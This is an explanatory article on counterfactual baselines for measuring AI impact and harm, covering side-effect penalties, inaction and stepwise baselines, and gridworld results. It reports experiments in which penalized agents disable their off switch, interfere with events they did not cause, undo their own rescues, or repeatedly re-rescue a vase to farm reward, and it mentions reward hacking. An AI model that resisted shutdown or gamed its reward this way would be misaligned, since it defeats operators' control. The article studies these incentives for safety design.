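# Counterfactual baselines for judging AI impact, influence and harm

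## What a baseline is and why the verdict depends on it

A baseline is the state, course of events or policy against which someone judges an actual outcome. Claims about the effects of an artificial intelligence (AI) system nearly always rest on one, though speakers often leave it unstated. Someone who says that a system saved lives, changed a voter's mind or injured a patient is comparing what happened with how things stood before, or with how they would otherwise have gone. Researchers who train AI agents use baselines to penalize side effects. Philosophers use them to define harm, and courts use one when they ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), a paper on training considerate agents, argues that good and bad are relative and mean something only against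 a reference.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, "baseline" can also mean a number subtracted from the reward, which is an unrelated use of the word. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that in the standard REINFORCE algorithm, subtracting this number changes the variance of the gradient estimate without biasing it.

### One hospital, four verdicts

The following example and its numbers are invented. A hospital buys an AI system that reads scans and flags the dangerous ones. In the system's first year 40 patients die, and whether that is a good result depends on what it is compared with.

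| Baseline | What it describes | Deaths | Verdict on the actual 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The year before, without the system | 45 | 5 fewer |
| Inaction | This year, with the system installed but silent | 70 | 30 fewer |
| Absence | This year, if the hospital had never installed it | 35 | 5 more |
| Default policy | This year, with the system following the best guideline | 30 | 10 more |

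A press officer would probably pick the starting state, because the hospital has both numbers on file and deaths went down. But other things also change in a year. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, the philosopher Daniel Immerman describes a patient with a steadily worsening disease, whose treatment slows his decline without stopping it. A before-and-after comparison counts the treatment as a harm, even though the disease caused the decline. Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds external factors constant, which is why medical researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the hospital, the same comparison could make a harmful system look beneficial. Suppose fewer severely ill patients arrived this year, so that deaths would have dropped from 45 to 35 without the system. The system then added 5 deaths that don't show up in the before-and-after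 comparison.

The inaction figure, 70, is so high because staff now rely on the system. When it arrived, the hospital moved half its radiologists to other work, and those who remain treat an unflagged scan as clear. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* calls this kind of lapse an omission error, when people fail to act because the automation gives no alert.

It is less clear whether clinicians also lose the underlying skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence, in which Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers did without AI. Their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centers introduced an AI detection system to 22.4% in the three months after. But this study also compares against a starting state, and a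 different mix of patients could explain some of the drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of such a system, and found no significant loss after it was removed. In both studies, the doctors knew when they were working without AI. The invented hospital's 70 comes from a worse situation, in which staff believe the system is running.

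Absence and inaction are easy to confuse, but they give very different numbers because an agent's mere presence can change its surroundings. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out in a footnote that an early proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein used a world in which nobody had ever deployed the agent, while later work used an agent that is present but does nothing. In the hospital, the system's presence adds 35 deaths and its flags prevent 30. A manager thinking of switching the system off tonight should use the inaction baseline of 70 deaths, while a manager at a similar hospital who has yet to buy one should use the absence baseline of 35.

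The last row uses a default policy, which is a specified course of action that doesn't have to be inaction. Here the default is the best guideline for such systems, and following it would have caught ten more of the patients who died.

### Policies, no-ops and causal models

A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation, for instance "flag every scan with an estimated risk above 5%". A no-op is an action that represents doing nothing for one time step. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume a no-op that has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. An agent that always chooses the no-op follows an inaction policy.

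An inaction baseline must also specify when the inaction begins. The *initial inaction baseline* is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing since the start, and the hospital's 70 is a figure for that world. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing only in place of its latest action. After a year of ordinary operation, the hospital would compare the system's response to the latest scan with no response to that one scan. Since a missed tumor may take months to kill, the comparison also needs an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onwards.

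Except for the starting state, all these baselines rest on counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened had something been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the form that matters for causation: "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". One way to compute such statements is with a structural causal model, a set of variables and equations that says how each variable depends on the others. The hospital needs three variables. Let *I* be 1 if the hospital has installed the system and 0 if it has not, let *F* be the number of deaths that the flags prevent, and let *D* be the number of deaths. Then

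$$F = 30 \cdot I, \qquad D = U + 35 \cdot I - F$$

The 35 is the cost of reliance. *U* covers everything outside the model, such as how ill the arriving patients are.

To answer a counterfactual question, we start from what actually happened. This year *I* was 1 and *D* was 40, so *U* must have been 35. We keep that value of *U*, replace the equation for whatever we want to change with a constant, and recalculate *D*. Silencing the system sets *F* to 0 and leaves *I* at 1, which gives 70 deaths. Removing the system sets *I* to 0, which also makes *F* 0, and gives 35. The guideline sets *F* to 40, which gives 30. The year before, there was no system and there were 45 deaths, so *U* was 45. In the before-and-after comparison, the drop in *U* from 45 to 35 is wrongly credited to the system.

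In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) build their definition of harm on models of this kind and stress that outcome data alone cannot settle a counterfactual. The hospital's files contain the 40 and the 45, but the other three figures come from the equations, so anyone who doubts the equations can reasonably doubt the verdicts.

### The baseline inside a penalty

Designers of AI agents need baselines because they cannot list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. They reward the task and subtract a penalty for disturbing the rest of the world. Lindner and colleagues give a general form that covers most proposals:

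$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{task}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state of the world at time *t* and $b_t$ is the baseline state. The deviation measure *d* turns the difference between them into a number, and the weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much that number counts against the task reward.

Krakovna and colleagues use two small cases to show what the weight on the penalty is for. One agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Another has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so a flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

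The baseline, the deviation measure and the weight are separate choices, and a bad choice of one is hard to fix by adjusting another. Suppose the hospital's system earns 100 points for reading a year's scans and nothing for staying silent, the baseline is inaction, and the deviation is the difference in deaths in either direction. Reading the scans reduces deaths from 70 to 40, a deviation of 30. With the weight λ at 5, the system scores 100 − 150 = −50 for reading the scans and 0 for staying silent, so silence scores higher even though 30 more people die. With λ at 3, reading the scans scores 10, so the system reads them. Silence scores higher once λ exceeds about 3.3, which a designer would not see from the formula alone.

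If only the deviation measure changes, so that it counts deaths above the baseline and ignores deaths below it, the penalty for reading scans disappears at every weight. The pressure to improve also disappears, because the actual system and the guideline both stay under 70 deaths and both score 100, assuming they earn the same task reward. Replacing the baseline with absence, while keeping λ at 5, gives the actual system a score of 75 and the guideline a score of 100.

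Published measures of deviation from a baseline differ in which changes they count. *Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues, measures how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, then averages the losses and ignores the gains. *Attainable utility*, from Turner and colleagues, averages changes in both directions in how well the agent could pursue a range of goals. A cruder measure counts only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. In Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld experiments, it failed with every baseline they tried.

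Lindner and colleagues describe a case in which adjusting the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help. An AI system running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. The reaction that produces the least waste may produce mostly toxic waste. A high weight makes the system shut the plant down, and a lower one risks a toxic release, because the penalty measures mass instead of toxicity. They also warn against the usual way of tuning λ, which is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful, because a single step down may take the agent from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

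The same separation appears when the baseline is a policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a stand-in for its designers' goal but badly on the goal itself. They penalize the agent for deviating from a base policy, and they compare measuring that deviation by the two policies' choice probabilities with measuring it by the situations the policies bring about. Penalizing differences in situations led to better results on the true objective in all their test environments. When they penalized differences in choice probabilities, they found it difficult in some environments to prevent hacking and still improve on the base policy.

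### What the agent caused and what it should have done

Baselines have two different uses. An attributing baseline filters out what the agent did not cause. The hospital's 35 is an example, because those deaths would have happened without the system and so should not be attributed to it. A normative baseline, such as the guideline's 30, specifies what the agent ought to have done.

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) argues that the baseline in a side-effect penalty should only filter out effects the agent did not cause. A commenter, adamShimi, pointed out that a baseline sometimes describes what should happen and sometimes something terrible, such as a car killing a pedestrian, and asked whether the penalty should distinguish between the two. Krakovna replied that the baseline shows what happens by default,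 and that penalizing the agent for effects it did not cause would give it a reason to interfere with them. Specifying what *should* happen usually takes human input for each new environment, which such penalties are largely meant to avoid. She added that if nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

That last step treats doing nothing as equivalent to never having been there. The two are often nearly equivalent, but in the hospital they differ by 35 deaths. Lindner and colleagues also require more of a baseline than Krakovna does. They want it to represent a *safe* policy, and they observe that doing nothing is a poor candidate when the agent is driving a car on a highway. A designer who picks a baseline for its safety is already relying on some view of what the agent ought to do.

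A normative baseline is also limited, because it does not show whether the hospital is better off with the system than without it. Comparing the system with the guideline shows only that it fell short by 10 deaths. If there would have been 60 deaths without the system, it would have saved 20 lives despite the same shortfall. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, raise this objection to theoretical work that measures AI agents against the best achievable result, because an agent can be well below the best and still do good. They draw the line between beneficial and detrimental at the value attained if nobody deploys the agent.

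Richens and colleagues let the user of their definition of harm specify a default action or policy. They liken asking whether an action was harmful to asking whether a treatment was effective, which cannot be answered without saying what it is compared with. (*A Causal Analysis of Harm (2022)* relies instead on a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm.) In one of their examples, a doctor fails to give a treatment that the guidelines require, and the patient dies. In another, a bystander with no duty of care does not treat the patient, who also dies. They take treatment as the default for the doctor and find harm, but for the bystander the default is no treatment, so the harm is zero. The defaults differ only because the doctor had a duty to treat. Duty does not always determine their choice of default, however. When a doctor follows the guidelines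 and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the drug, they compare with no treatment, because a comparison with the guidelines would show no harm. They offer no general method for choosing the default.

Immerman thinks the baseline for harm should not depend on duty. He considers an account on which you harm someone if you leave them worse off than if you had done the moral minimum, which is to meet your obligations and do no more. He imagines a parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it from attacking a toddler. The parent was obliged to throw the rock, so on this account the injured dog suffered no harm, which seems plainly wrong. He would instead compare the act with doing nothing to the dog.

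Immerman's choice of baseline has a drawback in cases of neglect. On his view, an owner who ignores a pet does nothing to it, and so does not harm it. Immerman accepts this because he thinks neglect can be very wrong without being a harm. By the same reasoning, an installed system that stays silent all year while 70 patients die has failed them without harming them. The hospital that installed it did cause harm, because only 35 would have died if it had done nothing.

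## Comparing with the starting state or with doing nothing

A side-effect penalty needs a baseline that a program can compute at every time step of training. The starting state and the two inaction baselines became the usual candidates because a designer can specify them without saying what the agent should do. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested them in small simulated worlds and found that each one can encourage unwanted behavior.

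### Computing each baseline at time *t*

Let $s_t$ be the actual state of the world at time *t*. Let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state at time *t* if the agent had acted as it did up to time *k* and taken only no-ops from then on. In this notation, which comes from Krakovna and colleagues, the baseline state $b_t$ is one of the following:

$$\begin{aligned} b_t &= s_0 && \text{(starting state)} \\ b_t &= s_t^{(0)} && \text{(initial inaction)} \\ b_t &= s_t^{(t-1)} && \text{(stepwise inaction)} \end{aligned}$$

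The starting-state baseline requires no prediction, because the program stores $s_0$ and compares every later state with it. For the initial inaction baseline, the program runs a model of the environment forward from $s_0$ through *t* no-ops. For the stepwise inaction baseline, it runs the model through a single no-op from $s_{t-1}$, the state just before the agent's latest action.

Suppose a vase stands on a conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break at step 4. The agent moves it to the floor at step 2 and then does nothing, so at step 10 the actual vase is intact on the floor. In the starting-state baseline it is intact on the belt, and in the initial inaction baseline it is broken. In the stepwise baseline it is intact on the floor, as in reality, because the agent's latest action was a no-op.

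Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency*. They point out that a designer who chooses a baseline makes an assumption about how the world comes to be in good order. A designer who compares with the starting state assumes the world was in good order when the agent arrived. One who uses initial inaction assumes that processes already under way will put it in order, and one who uses stepwise inaction assumes that people and processes keep rearranging it in response to what the agent does.

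That last assumption matters when people react to the agent. Suppose an agent cooks an omelette and someone eats it. If the agent had done nothing since the start, the eggs would still be there and an omelette would still be possible. Compared with that world, eating the omelette removes an option, so the agent can reduce its penalty by keeping the omelette away from the diner. With the stepwise baseline, the omelette has already been cooked in the comparison world and the diner eats it there too, so stepping in doesn't reduce the agent's penalty.

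### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline has trouble with delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts an intact vase *on* the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is intact in both the actual state and the baseline, so the penalty is small or zero. When the vase breaks, the program computes the baseline from the state one step earlier, in which the vase was already about to fall, so it breaks in the baseline too. The program never compares a broken vase with an intact one, and so never penalizes the agent for the breakage.

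Inaction rollouts repair this by extending both states into the future. The program simulates a run of no-ops from $s_t$, where the vase breaks, and another from $b_t$, where it stays safely on the floor. It then charges the agent for the difference as soon as it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at one chosen step, which misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step, with weights that shrink over time. They give a state *s* the rollout value

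$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V(s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the state *k* no-ops after *s*, *V* is whatever measure of value the penalty uses, and the discount γ is a number just below 1.

Suppose *V* is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it breaks, and γ is 0.99. The baseline state has a rollout value of 1. From the actual state, the vase is intact only at *k* = 0 and *k* = 1, so the rollout value is 0.01 × (1 + 0.99), or about 0.02. The penalty for the agent's action is therefore about 0.98 before weighting, compared with 0 without rollouts. The penalty disappears if the model leaves out the end of the belt, because it then fails to predict the fall.

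### The deviation measures in the experiments

The experiments paired these baselines with the three deviation measures from the previous section. Two of them use reachability. Let $R(x;y)$ be 1 if the agent is already in state *y*, $\gamma_r^n$ if it needs *n* steps to get there from *x*, and 0 if it can never get there. With $\gamma_r = 1$ the measure is *undiscounted* and registers only whether a state is reachable. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$ it is *discounted*, and extra steps count as a small loss. The measures are

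$$\begin{aligned} \text{unreachability} &= 1 - R(s_t; b_t) \\ \text{relative reachability} &= \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(b_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big) \\ \text{attainable utility} &= \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r} \big|V_r(b_t) - V_r(s_t)\big| \end{aligned}$$

where *S* is the set of all states, $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of reward functions, and $V_r(s)$ is the most reward of kind *r* that the agent could collect from state *s*. Krakovna and colleagues tested the last two measures in two versions, one that counts only losses and one that counts all changes.

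A room with two vases illustrates relative reachability. Each vase is either intact or broken, so the room has four possible states. The agent can reach all four while both vases are intact, two after it breaks one vase, and only one after it breaks both. Undiscounted relative reachability, which measures the fraction of states the agent can no longer reach, is therefore 1/2 for one broken vase and 3/4 for two.

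### Sushi on a belt

Krakovna and colleagues first published their paper in 2018 and revised it in 2019, after Turner's group had proposed the stepwise baseline. They trained agents in small simulated grid worlds using tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. A performance score, hidden from the agent, measured how well its behavior matched what the designers wanted, with 1 for the desired behavior and 0 for the undesired behavior.

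For each penalty in each world, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score, so a result of 0 means that none of the eight weights helped.

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt on the way. Pushing the dish off is an example of *interference*, in which an agent prevents a change it did not cause because it would be penalized for that change under the baseline.

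With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. The dish exists in the starting state, so when the person eats it, every state that contains the dish becomes unreachable. The agent is then penalized as if it had destroyed the dish itself. Both routes to the goal earn the same reward, so even a tiny penalty determines which one the agent takes. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so adding this penalty lowered the score. With either inaction baseline, the person eats the dish in the comparison world too, and every measure scored close to 1.

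Unreachability also passed with the starting-state baseline, but only because of how the gridworld is built. The agent can never restore the starting state, so the penalty stays at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called this an artifact of the gridworld. She also said that for a while she had only the sushi example to explain interference.

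A formal definition came from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Instead of penalizing lost options, they give the agent an extra reward for its ability to complete possible later tasks. To test for interference, they take away the reward for the current task and leave only this extra reward. An incentive to interfere exists if some policy π then earns more than the baseline policy π′:

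$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

where *W* is the total discounted extra reward from the starting state. In their smallest example, the world moves by default from state $x_0$ to state $x_1$ and can never return, but the agent can hold it at $x_0$. Let $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ be the probabilities that a later task requires $x_0$ or $x_1$. Holding the world back pays whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. With γ at 0.99, it pays unless the later task is at least a hundred times more likely to require $x_1$. The agent loses little by waiting, because it can still move to $x_1$ in one step.

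To remedy this, they imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. The real agent gets credit for a later task only once both agents have completed it, so saving the sushi earns nothing. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the world is deterministic, meaning chance plays no part.

The comparison is harder when events are random. On AXRP, Krakovna described a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. The agent should leave the sushi for the person if they were going to come, and it shouldn't destroy the sushi even if they weren't. Averaging over the two cases therefore gives the wrong baseline. A simulator can replay the same random events for both agents, but Krakovna did not know how to do this in the real world.

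### The rescued vase

The vase world uses the belt from the earlier example. The agent earns a one-time reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. With the initial inaction baseline, the agents using discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability both scored 0. They took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. This is *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes effects of its own earlier actions to move back towards the baseline.

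The vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Even a measure that counts only lost options penalizes this deviation, although the agent could still break the vase at any time. As Krakovna explained on AXRP, breaking a rescued vase takes a few extra steps. With discounting, those steps count as a small loss of options, and the agent is penalized for that loss at every step while the vase is intact.

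Suppose the weighted penalty for the loss is *p* points per step, and the agent takes the vase off at step 2. (Apart from the 50 points and the 20 steps, these figures are invented.) If the agent then stands still, it is penalized for 18 steps and ends with 50 − 18*p*. If it puts the vase back and is penalized for only 4 steps before the vase breaks, it ends with 50 − 4*p*, which is 14*p* more. With *p* at 1, the totals are 32 for standing still and 46 for putting the vase back.

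The vase breaks at every positive weight *p*, which would explain why the search over weights still ended in a score of 0. A smaller *p* shrinks the gain but never removes it. Once *p* exceeds 12.5, even the shorter rescue loses the agent more than 50 points, so the agent leaves the vase on the belt from the beginning.

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized only once, when it takes the vase off. If the penalty is 10 points, the agent ends with 40. From then on, the baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent gets no penalty for standing still but would get a new one for putting the vase back.

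The table combines the results from the sushi and vase worlds. The last column covers a third world, in which the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest path leaves the box stuck in a corner, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. After either push, the agent can't return exactly to the starting state because it ends up on the other side of the box, so unreachability gives both the same penalty.

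| Deviation measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Avoids both faults | Offsets | Avoids both faults | No |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Avoids both faults | Avoids both faults | Avoids both faults | No |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Interferes | Offsets | Avoids both faults | Yes |
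| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Interferes | Avoids both faults | Avoids both faults | Yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | Interferes | Offsets | Avoids both faults | Yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Interferes | Offsets some of the time | Avoids both faults | Yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | Interferes | Offsets | Avoids both faults | Yes |

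Undiscounted relative reachability avoids offsetting under the initial inaction baseline if it counts only losses of reachability. An agent that has taken the vase off the belt can still reach every state it could reach from the baseline, so it receives no penalty and has no reason to undo the rescue. If the measure also counts gains, it penalizes the rescue, so the agent offsets the rescue.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern using attainable utility and agents that planned nine steps ahead. With the starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a pallet that was already on its way to a person. With the initial inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. With stepwise inaction, it did neither.

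Krakovna has since become less fond of the vase test. On AXRP she said that the reward was badly designed, because the agent gets it for rescuing the vase, regardless of what happens to the vase afterwards. In an early version, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect more reward. She prevented this by arranging the belt so that the agent cannot catch up with a vase it has put back. A reward for every step on which the vase is intact would remove the incentive to break it. She also no longer favors the stepwise baseline, because it discourages useful offsetting too, such as closing a door the agent had to open.

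### The off switch

A designer could penalize changes from the previous state, which avoids having to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. But when operators are about to switch the agent off, this penalty favors resistance, because the agent is still running in the state used for comparison. Suppose the agent's attainable utility is 10 while it is running and 0 once it is off. If the agent accepts the shutdown, its attainable utility falls by 10 and it is penalized for that change, whereas disabling the switch keeps the utility at 10 and incurs no penalty.

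An inaction baseline can reverse this. If the agent does nothing, the operators switch it off, so the baseline value is 0. Accepting shutdown then carries no penalty, and disabling the switch carries a penalty of 10. This works only if the measure counts gains, because an agent that avoids shutdown has more options than the baseline, and a measure that counts only losses ignores the extra options. Turner and colleagues chose to penalize changes in both directions for this reason.

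Krakovna and colleagues tested the argument in a world where the agent can disable its off switch. With the initial inaction baseline, agents using the losses-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents using the versions that count all changes left it alone. Undiscounted, losses-only relative reachability failed this test, though it had passed the sushi, vase and box tests with the same baseline. No deviation measure they tried with initial inaction passed all four tests. Counting all changes can also discourage the agent from improving things.

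Turner's group passed all of their tests, including one with an off switch, by combining the stepwise baseline with rollouts and a measure that counts all changes. Without rollouts, the agent disabled the switch. It had two steps to do so, and a one-step comparison assumes that an agent that waits now will disable it at the next step. If the measure's only reward function rewards staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch at once is just 1 before weighting. Compared with an actual shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their usual discount of 0.996.

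The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, every agent with that baseline left the switch alone, which they suggest is probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner's starting-state agent disabled the switch unless the penalty weight was above 1. Turner's result is what the shutdown argument would lead you to expect, since the agent is running in the starting state.

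### Larger worlds and language-model agents

The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is practical only in very small worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. It concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

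*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied attainable utility to SafeLife, whose worlds have billions of possible states. It replaced the large set of reward functions with a single function that a neural network learned from random exploration. Its penalty compares each action with one no-op and uses no rollouts.

In a task where new cells keep appearing at random, the agent caused 39% of an ordinary agent's side effects and earned 111% of its reward. In the three tasks without random new cells, it caused roughly 28%, 63% and 75% of the ordinary agent's side effects. It earned less reward than the ordinary agent in the task with 63%. When the researchers raised the penalty weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

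They also tested a simple starting-state penalty, which charges the agent for every cell that differs from its initial value. In two of the tasks without random new cells, this prevented more side effects than attainable utility did, but the agent also earned less reward. When little changes on its own, the starting state is close to what inaction would produce. But in the task with random new cells, the agent usually earned no reward and wandered erratically.

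To score side effects in these experiments, Turner and colleagues compared the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have developed naturally over the same period. So they trained the agent with a stepwise comparison but scored it with one that runs from the start.

Krakovna and colleagues also tried a neural-network approximation of their future-task method in 2020. In the sushi world, adding the baseline policy cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 cases per episode. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes, but the approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per episode there, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

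All of these worlds include a no-op action. Krakovna said on AXRP that "doing nothing" has no clear meaning outside toy environments. For a language-model agent halfway through editing a company's code, it could mean making no further edits, undoing the unfinished ones or handing the work back to a person, and each would leave the code in a different state.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) found that a penalty modeled on attainable utility substantially reduced ethical violations by language-model agents in text-based games while largely preserving their reward. The games don't let agents do nothing, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. The result is encouraging for this form of penalty, but it doesn't test inaction as a baseline.

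## When an agent should undo its own effects

The stepwise baseline removes an agent's incentive to put a rescued vase back on the belt, but it also removes any reason to close a door the agent opened. In a 2020 post, Krakovna called this a fundamental problem with the stepwise baseline, which her group had recommended a year earlier.

### The front door and the cancer cure

Krakovna and colleagues give a version of the door example in their paper on future tasks. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. Closing the door is offsetting, and it is what the owner would want.

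Krakovna's test for whether an agent should undo an effect is whether the effect is part of the task's objective. An agent sent shopping should close the door of the house, because it opened the door only to get out. In the conveyor-belt world, the task was to keep the vase from breaking, so putting it back on the belt would defeat the task. Lindner and colleagues make the same distinction between states that are instrumental to the task and consequences of completing it.

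Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example of bad offsetting. An AI system told to cure cancer with minimal impact finds the cure, then kills enough people to keep the world's annual death rate where it would have been without the cure. People wanted the cure because it would reduce deaths, so the system should not undo that reduction.

People can apply this test easily, but it is hard to write into a program. A designer might exempt everything that follows from completing the task. Arbital's counterexample is a system that has to paint all cars pink and does it with self-replicating nanomachines. The owners' surprise and the nanomachines' continued spread both follow from the paint job, but only the surprise is acceptable. A narrower rule might exempt only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. But a system told to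 shut down a nuclear plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown would release some.

### The case against the stepwise baseline

Krakovna's argument has four premises:

1. A side-effect penalty should cover delayed effects.
2. Some tasks require an action that sets a harmful delayed effect going.
3. With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent pays for that effect when it takes the action, whether or not it later prevents the harm.
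4. From then on the harm is part of the baseline, so preventing it saves the agent nothing and may cost a further penalty.

An agent with this baseline therefore has no incentive to stop a harm it has already set in motion. This problem depends on the second premise. If the agent could leave the house through a door that closes by itself, the rollout penalty would lead it to use that door.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the early proposal for an absence baseline, argued instead in the comments that the agent needs to know what its effects mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon taking flight is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should give more weight to the pedestrian's death.

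### The red light, step by step

The pedestrian comes from her second example, in which an agent has to drive down a straight road from A to B. It starts parked at A ($s_0$). Once it accelerates, it keeps moving at a constant speed ($s_1$), so "doing nothing" then means driving. Ahead of it, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. If the agent does nothing, it runs the light and hits the pedestrian ($s_2$), then reaches B ($s_3$). To avoid the collision, it has to stop ($s_4$) and accelerate again when the road is clear ($s_5$).

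The numbers in this example are invented, because Krakovna gives none. Reaching B earns 50 points by either route. The penalty is 20 points whenever the pedestrian is alive in one of the two compared worlds and dead in the other, and the car's position does not affect it.

| Move | New state | Stepwise penalty, with rollouts | Initial inaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate away from A | $s_1$ | 20 | 0 |
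| Drive on through the red light | $s_2$ | 0 | 20 |
| Continue to B | $s_3$ | 0 | 20 |
| Or: stop at the light | $s_4$ | 20 | 0 |
| Accelerate again and drive to B | $s_5$ | 0 | 0 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the program first compares accelerating with staying parked. If the agent accelerates and then does nothing more, the pedestrian dies, so setting off is penalized 20 points. At $s_1$, the no-op is to keep driving. If the agent drives on, the actual world matches the baseline, and the collision adds no further penalty. The pedestrian dies in the baseline, so stopping to save them counts as a deviation and is penalized another 20. The agent ends with 30 points if it runs the light and 10 if it stops.

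Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't fix this. If the pedestrian counts for *p* points instead of 20, running the light earns 50 − *p* and stopping earns 50 − 2*p*, so the agent runs the light unless *p* exceeds 50, in which case it never leaves A. A measure that counts only losses would add no penalty for stopping, and the two routes would tie. But stopping delays the reward, so an agent that discounts future rewards at all would still prefer the collision.

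With an initial inaction baseline, the comparison world always has the car parked at A and the pedestrian alive, so running the light earns 50 − 40 = 10 and stopping earns the full 50.

The problem comes partly from the rollouts, which assume that the agent will never act again. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent judged this way can jump but cannot plan its landing, and they suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead. At the red light, an agent that planned to stop would then incur no penalty for setting off. If the measure counts only losses, it would finish with 50 points, against 30 for an agent that planned to drive on. If the measure counts all changes, stopping still carries a 20-point penalty and the two plans tie. Unfortunately, the losses-only measures are the ones under which agents disabled their off switch in the experiments with initial inaction.

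### Three repairs

Krakovna mainly proposes returning to the initial inaction baseline, which permits every kind of offsetting, and using the task reward to discourage the bad kind. The designer does this by rewarding every state in which the task remains done. Krakovna concedes that a reward cannot list everything an agent should leave alone, but thinks we can reasonably expect it to capture what the agent is supposed to achieve. In the vase world, the agent then leaves the vase on the floor as long as the reward for each step with the vase intact exceeds the penalty for one step of deviation.

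Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding an agent for the finished state so that it won't undo its work. A reward high enough to prevent the undoing may also make the agent pursue the rewarded states despite their side effects. For instance, an agent rewarded for keeping a vase intact might lock everyone out of the room. Many tasks, such as running a chemical plant, also have no finished state to reward, because the agent receives reward as it works. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

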